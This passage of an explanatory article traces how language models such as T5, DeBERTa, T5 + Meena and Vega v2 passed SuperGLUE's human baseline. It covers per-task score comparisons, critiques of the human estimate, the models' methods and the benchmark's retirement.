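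Other choices pushed the human score up. ReCoRD and CB include only items that people had answered correctly or consistently, and WiC's makers removed pairs of closely related senses, on which annotators scored just 57%. Several task scores, including the two perfect ones, also come from majority votes of five people, which are usually more accurate than one typical person's answers. By comparison, Nangia and Bowman cite an earlier study in which individual crowdworkers averaged 92.1% on the original public Winograd sentences, which are similar but not identical to WSC's items.

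The source papers differ on what their figures represent. Nangia and Bowman present theirs as a low estimate. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados call 80% an estimated upper bound, and Khashabi and colleagues treat human performance on MultiRC as an estimate of the best achievable result. SuperGLUE averages these figures, so 89.8 is neither a lower nor an upper bound on human performance. The label "conservative" fits some of the task scores much better than others.

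Tedeschi and colleagues find no real evidence that language models are superhuman, but they add that without a fair comparison, nobody can claim that people are still ahead either. Among other changes, they recommend that benchmark makers publish every annotator's individual answers. Researchers could then recalculate the human score under a different voting rule and see how much the best and worst annotators differed.

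## How did models pass the human score, and what happened to SuperGLUE afterwards?

BERT++ started 18.3 points below SuperGLUE's human score of 89.8. Models closed about 95% of that gap within ten weeks of the public launch. RoBERTa raised the best score to 84.6, and Google's T5 reached 88.9 in October 2019. The last point took another fourteen months. Microsoft's DeBERTa and a second Google system, T5 + Meena, passed the human score in the second half of December 2020.

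| System | Developer | Date of the score | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT++ | SuperGLUE team | 2019 | 71.5 |
| RoBERTa | Facebook and University of Washington | 2019 | 84.6 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 88.9 (later 89.3) |
| DeBERTa, single model | Microsoft | 29 December 2020 | 89.9 |
| T5 + Meena | Google | 5 January 2021 | 90.2 |
| DeBERTa, ensemble | Microsoft | 6 January 2021 | 90.3 |
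| Vega v2 | JD.com and partners | 8 October 2022 | 91.3 |

Most of RoBERTa's lead over BERT++ came from COPA, ReCoRD, MultiRC and WSC, where it scored 17 to 25 points higher. On WiC, the word-sense task, it scored only 0.3 points higher.

### T5: one format for every task

BERT needs an extra output layer for each new task. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020) removed that need by treating every task as taking text as input and producing text as output. For an entailment item, the paper's model, T5, receives the name of the task, the premise "I hate pigeons" and the hypothesis "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity" as one line of text, and has to write the word "entailment". Translation works the same way, except that the output is a sentence in another language.

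For pretraining, the Google team collected about 750 gigabytes of English web text and cleaned it with simple rules, such as keeping only lines that end in punctuation. T5 had to fill in stretches of words removed from passages. The team also mixed some labelled tasks into pretraining, then fine-tuned the model separately on each SuperGLUE task.

Raffel and colleagues changed their training for small tasks because the model could have memorised the examples. Their usual training step used 2,048 text sequences, so each step would have repeated all 250 of CB's examples several times. They cut the number to eight and saved the model every 1,000 steps, so that they could go back to a copy from before memorisation began.

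They trained T5 in five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

| Parameters | SuperGLUE score | COPA |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 | 46.0 |
| 220 million | 76.2 | 71.2 |
| 770 million | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| 3 billion | 86.4 | 92.0 |
| 11 billion | 88.9 | 94.8 |

Most of T5's advantage came from size. The version with 220 million parameters, somewhat smaller than the BERT model in the SuperGLUE baselines, beat BERT++, and scaling up to 11 billion parameters added another 12.7 points. To see what else had helped, Raffel and colleagues compared models of the 220-million size on SuperGLUE's development data. Their starting design scored 71.4, or 73.9 with about thirty times as much pretraining. T5 scored 75.6 with that same longer pretraining.

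The published paper gives T5's average as 88.9, but the task scores beside it average 89.3, which is also the figure on later leaderboards. The team probably updated the task scores but not the average.

### A forecast that missed

With T5 about a point short of 90 on SuperGLUE, 74 forecasters on the public forecasting site Metaculus put an 85% chance on a single language model averaging at least 90 by May 2020. No model did, and the first score of 90 came more than seven months after the deadline.

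T5's results suggest why the last point took so long to gain. T5 already outscored people on BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD. It fell furthest behind them on COPA and WSC, where the human score is perfect and there is very little training data. Microsoft and Google improved on both tasks using different methods.

### DeBERTa: separate vectors for content and position

DeBERTa has 1.5 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as T5. Like BERT and T5, it is a Transformer, a network that builds its representation of each word using those of the other words in the text. An attention score for each pair of words determines how much one word's representation draws on the other's.

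BERT adds together a vector (a list of numbers) for a word's content and another for its position, and computes attention scores from the sum. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, kept the two apart. Their position vectors record how far one word is from another, and the score for words *i* and *j* has three parts:

score(*i*, *j*) = content(*i*) · content(*j*) + content(*i*) · position(*i*, *j*) + content(*j*) · position(*j*, *i*)

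The dot stands for a product that is large when two vectors match, after the network has applied its learned weights. The first part depends only on the words themselves. The other two parts let the score change with distance, so "deep" and "learning" can affect each other strongly when they are adjacent and weakly when they are in different sentences. Earlier models with relative positions lacked the third part.

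Relative positions alone aren't always enough for DeBERTa to predict the hidden words in pretraining. For example, He and colleagues consider "a new store opened beside the new mall" with "store" and "mall" hidden. Both words follow "new", so their immediate surroundings look alike, but only "store" is the subject of the sentence. DeBERTa therefore adds each word's absolute position in the text just before it predicts the hidden words, whereas BERT adds absolute positions at the start.

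He and colleagues tested these parts on a small DeBERTa with RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams in China. The full model scored 71.7. It scored 69.3 without the second part of the attention score, 69.6 without the third, and 70.3 without the late use of absolute position. The value of absolute position is less certain than these figures suggest, because Vega v2's developers later found in preliminary tests that it did not help and left it out.

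Microsoft also changed how it fine-tuned the large model. The new method makes small, random-looking changes to the word vectors of a training example and penalises the model if its answer shifts. Such training can become unstable in large models, where the vectors vary widely in size, so He and colleagues first brought the vectors to a common scale. In their conference slides, they report scores on GLUE's development data of 90.0 for the earlier large DeBERTa, 91.2 for the version with 1.5 billion parameters and 91.9 with the new fine-tuning.

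A single DeBERTa model scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE. An ensemble, which combines the answers of several models, scored 90.3. The ensemble scored higher than the single model on CB, COPA and WiC and the same on the other five tasks.

### T5 + Meena: a language model that writes training examples

Google had not explained T5 + Meena when the model took the lead. In September 2021, Wang, Yu and colleagues at Google described the method in *Towards Zero-Label Language Learning* and reported a slightly improved score of 90.4. They used a large language model, a variant of Google's chatbot Meena, to write extra training examples for T5.

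The Google team had the language model write new examples, instead of labelling existing ones as is usual. They showed it some unlabelled examples and a description of the label they wanted, and it wrote a new example to fit. They argue that this is closer to the text a language model learns from. On the web, for instance, a film's star rating usually comes before the review, so a model gets more training in writing a review to match a rating than in predicting a rating from a review.

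The team then fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on the generated examples and the original labelled ones. The extra data helped most on tasks with few labelled examples, raising the COPA score from 94.8 to 98.0 and the WSC score from 93.8 to 96.6.

### Which system passed people first?

Google reports the earlier date for passing the human score, but Microsoft took the public lead first. According to a footnote in Google's paper, its method was the first to surpass human performance "as of Dec 20, 2020". Microsoft's He et al. report that their single model did so on 29 December. But Clark (2021) writes in the newsletter *Import AI 230*, published on 4 January, that Microsoft "very briefly" led with 89.9 before Google passed it with 90 in the final days of December.

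The accounts are consistent if Google had its result on 20 December but published it only after Microsoft's entry appeared. The rules allow this because results stay private until the entrant asks to show them. In that case, Google's system was the first to beat the human score, and Microsoft's was the first publicly shown to do so. However, the footnote gives no score for 20 December, and both companies were describing their own results.

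Windows Central's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* lists T5 + Meena at 90.2 on 5 January, with the DeBERTa ensemble overtaking it at 90.3 a day later. Microsoft's claim to be the first to pass the human score applies only to "the single DeBERTa model", which scored 89.9. That model beat the human score by 0.09 points before rounding, about what a system gains by answering one more of WSC's 146 items correctly.

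### Where the points came from

None of the first systems to pass the overall human score did so on every task. Where a task has two metrics, the table shows their average, and the last row omits MultiRC.

| Task | People | T5 | DeBERTa, single | T5 + Meena | Vega v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 90.5 |
| CB | 97.4 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 99.4 |
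| MultiRC | 66.9 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 75.3 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 93.8 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| **SuperGLUE score** | **89.8** | **89.3** | **89.9** | **90.2** | **91.3** |
| **Average without MultiRC** | **93.1** | **91.2** | **91.9** | **92.3** | **93.6** |

DeBERTa and T5 + Meena each beat people on three tasks and trailed them on five. Their averages passed the human average only because of MultiRC, where DeBERTa's nine-point lead added 1.1 points to its average. Without MultiRC, the single DeBERTa model averages 1.2 points below people and T5 + Meena averages 0.8 below.

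Raffel and colleagues had already noticed in 2019 that T5 beat people by a wide margin on MultiRC and ReCoRD, and suspected that the metrics might favour machines. On MultiRC, the exact-match rule explains part of the margin. If MultiRC were scored on F1 alone, people would average 91.7 across the benchmark, the single DeBERTa model 91.4 and T5 + Meena 91.8, so only T5 + Meena would still pass the human score. But T5 also beat people on MultiRC's F1, by 88.1 to 81.8, so the exact-match rule can't explain the whole margin. T5 may also have learned quirks of the answer key during fine-tuning.

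Leaving out MultiRC helps people because it is the task where the models did best against them. Leaving out WSC instead, where votes among five people produced a perfect human score, would put DeBERTa ahead by 0.7 points. MultiRC is the better candidate for removal because its human score is the hardest to trace and its answer key has known faults, but the result depends on which task is removed. On these figures, the best models in January 2021 were roughly level with the human estimate, though their strengths differed from people's.

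By October 2022, models compared better with people. Vega v2 beat people on five tasks. With MultiRC excluded, its overall score was still half a point higher than theirs, though that lead is within the sampling error of the human score. On the same seven tasks, two other models near the top of the leaderboard, Google's ST-MoE-32B and Microsoft's Turing NLR v5, had about the same overall score as people.

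Models had the most trouble matching the human score on WiC. The five best systems in Tedeschi and colleagues' table scored between 77.1 and 77.7, against 80.0 for people. That gap is only slightly larger than the standard error of the human figure, so it is weak evidence that people are better at the task.

People also kept a lead on the broad diagnostic set, the hand-built sentence pairs that don't count towards the score. They scored 76.6, while four of the five systems scored between 67.8 and 72.9, far above BERT++'s 38. The fifth, Vega v2, scored −0.4, which is chance level, even though it had the best RTE score and entrants are supposed to label the diagnostic pairs with their RTE model. It also scored a perfect 100 for gender parity, which a system can get by giving every item the same answer. Vega's developers may have uploaded filler answers for the uncounted sets.

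### Reactions in January 2021

Bowman told VentureBeat that there was "no reason to believe that SuperGLUE will be able to detect further progress", beyond a small remaining margin. He said that the tasks had been among the hardest of their kind freely available two years earlier, and that no successor was coming in the near term.

Clark called the result good because a high score across several distinct tasks indicated a fair amount of generality, and bad because the field had lost a way to interpret further progress. He wanted more tests, and harder ones, and pointed to Dynabench, a project in which people write test items to exploit the weaknesses of current models.

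Microsoft called DeBERTa's score a milestone toward general AI but wrote that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. It explained that people can take on a new task with few or no demonstrations by drawing on what they learned from other tasks. SuperGLUE's main leaderboard did not test this ability, since entrants could fine-tune on every task's training set.

In 2020, GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with only a few examples of each task in its input and no fine-tuning. That was about the same as BERT++ and 17.5 points below T5. On WiC, it scored 49.4, no better than guessing.

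### After the crossing

Leaderboard results soon supported Bowman's view. The best score rose by only 0.1 points between 6 January and 14 June 2021, to 90.4. On a second Metaculus question, which opened in December 2020, forecasters' median prediction for the best score on 14 June was 90.5. Their task was easier than in the earlier forecast because they could see the January results before the question closed in mid-February.

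The top score did not rise a full point above DeBERTa's 90.3 until October 2022. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) reports a score of 91.3 for Vega v2, a model with 6 billion parameters. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, scored 90.4. The two models differ in design, so this is not a clean test of size, but developers can learn little about scale from a benchmark on which a ninety-fold difference in parameters no longer shows.

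Zhong and colleagues attribute Vega's score partly to a second round of pretraining. They ran the model over its training text again to find words it still predicted badly, then trained it further on those words. For example, in a sentence that called Thomas Edison "an American inventor", the model rated "excellent" as slightly more likely than "American". For CB, COPA and WSC, they also reused what the model had learned from related tasks.

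Zhong and colleagues also used "transductive fine-tuning", in which a model labels some data and then trains on its own labels, to narrow the difference between the training and test sets. They cite machine translation as the precedent, where the data are often the test inputs. SuperGLUE forbids using unlabelled test items during development. Zhong and colleagues do not specify which data they used, so it is unclear whether training Vega broke this rule.

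Competition then largely stopped. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, classes SuperGLUE as a historical benchmark, effectively retired since late 2022. SuperGLUE was useful for comparing leading systems for only a short time, but this was not exceptional. Models passed its human score about 16 months after launch, while the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026.

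SuperGLUE still left more room for improvement when researchers limited what their systems could use, for example to test whether they could adapt a model by training fewer parameters. An entry called SPoT left the T5 network unchanged and trained only a short set of vectors to place before each input. Its score of 89.2 was not a record, but it showed that this method could nearly match full fine-tuning of T5.

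Other researchers restricted the labelled data. Wang and colleagues at Google trained a 770-million-parameter T5 entirely on examples that their language model had written, with no human labels, and scored 78.1. iPET and ADAPET, two methods that learned from a few labelled examples, scored 75.4 and 76.0. All three scores were more than ten points below the human score, so differences between methods were still easy to see.

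Chatbots could also be tested with instructions but no examples. In evaluations from early 2023 that Tedeschi and colleagues collected, ChatGPT scored 86.8 on BoolQ and 85.2 on RTE this way, but only 58.0 on COPA, where guessing gets 50. GPT-3, an older model, had scored 92.0 on COPA with a few examples in its input. ChatGPT's low score was therefore probably due more to how the evaluators posed the questions than to any inability to tell a cause from an effect.
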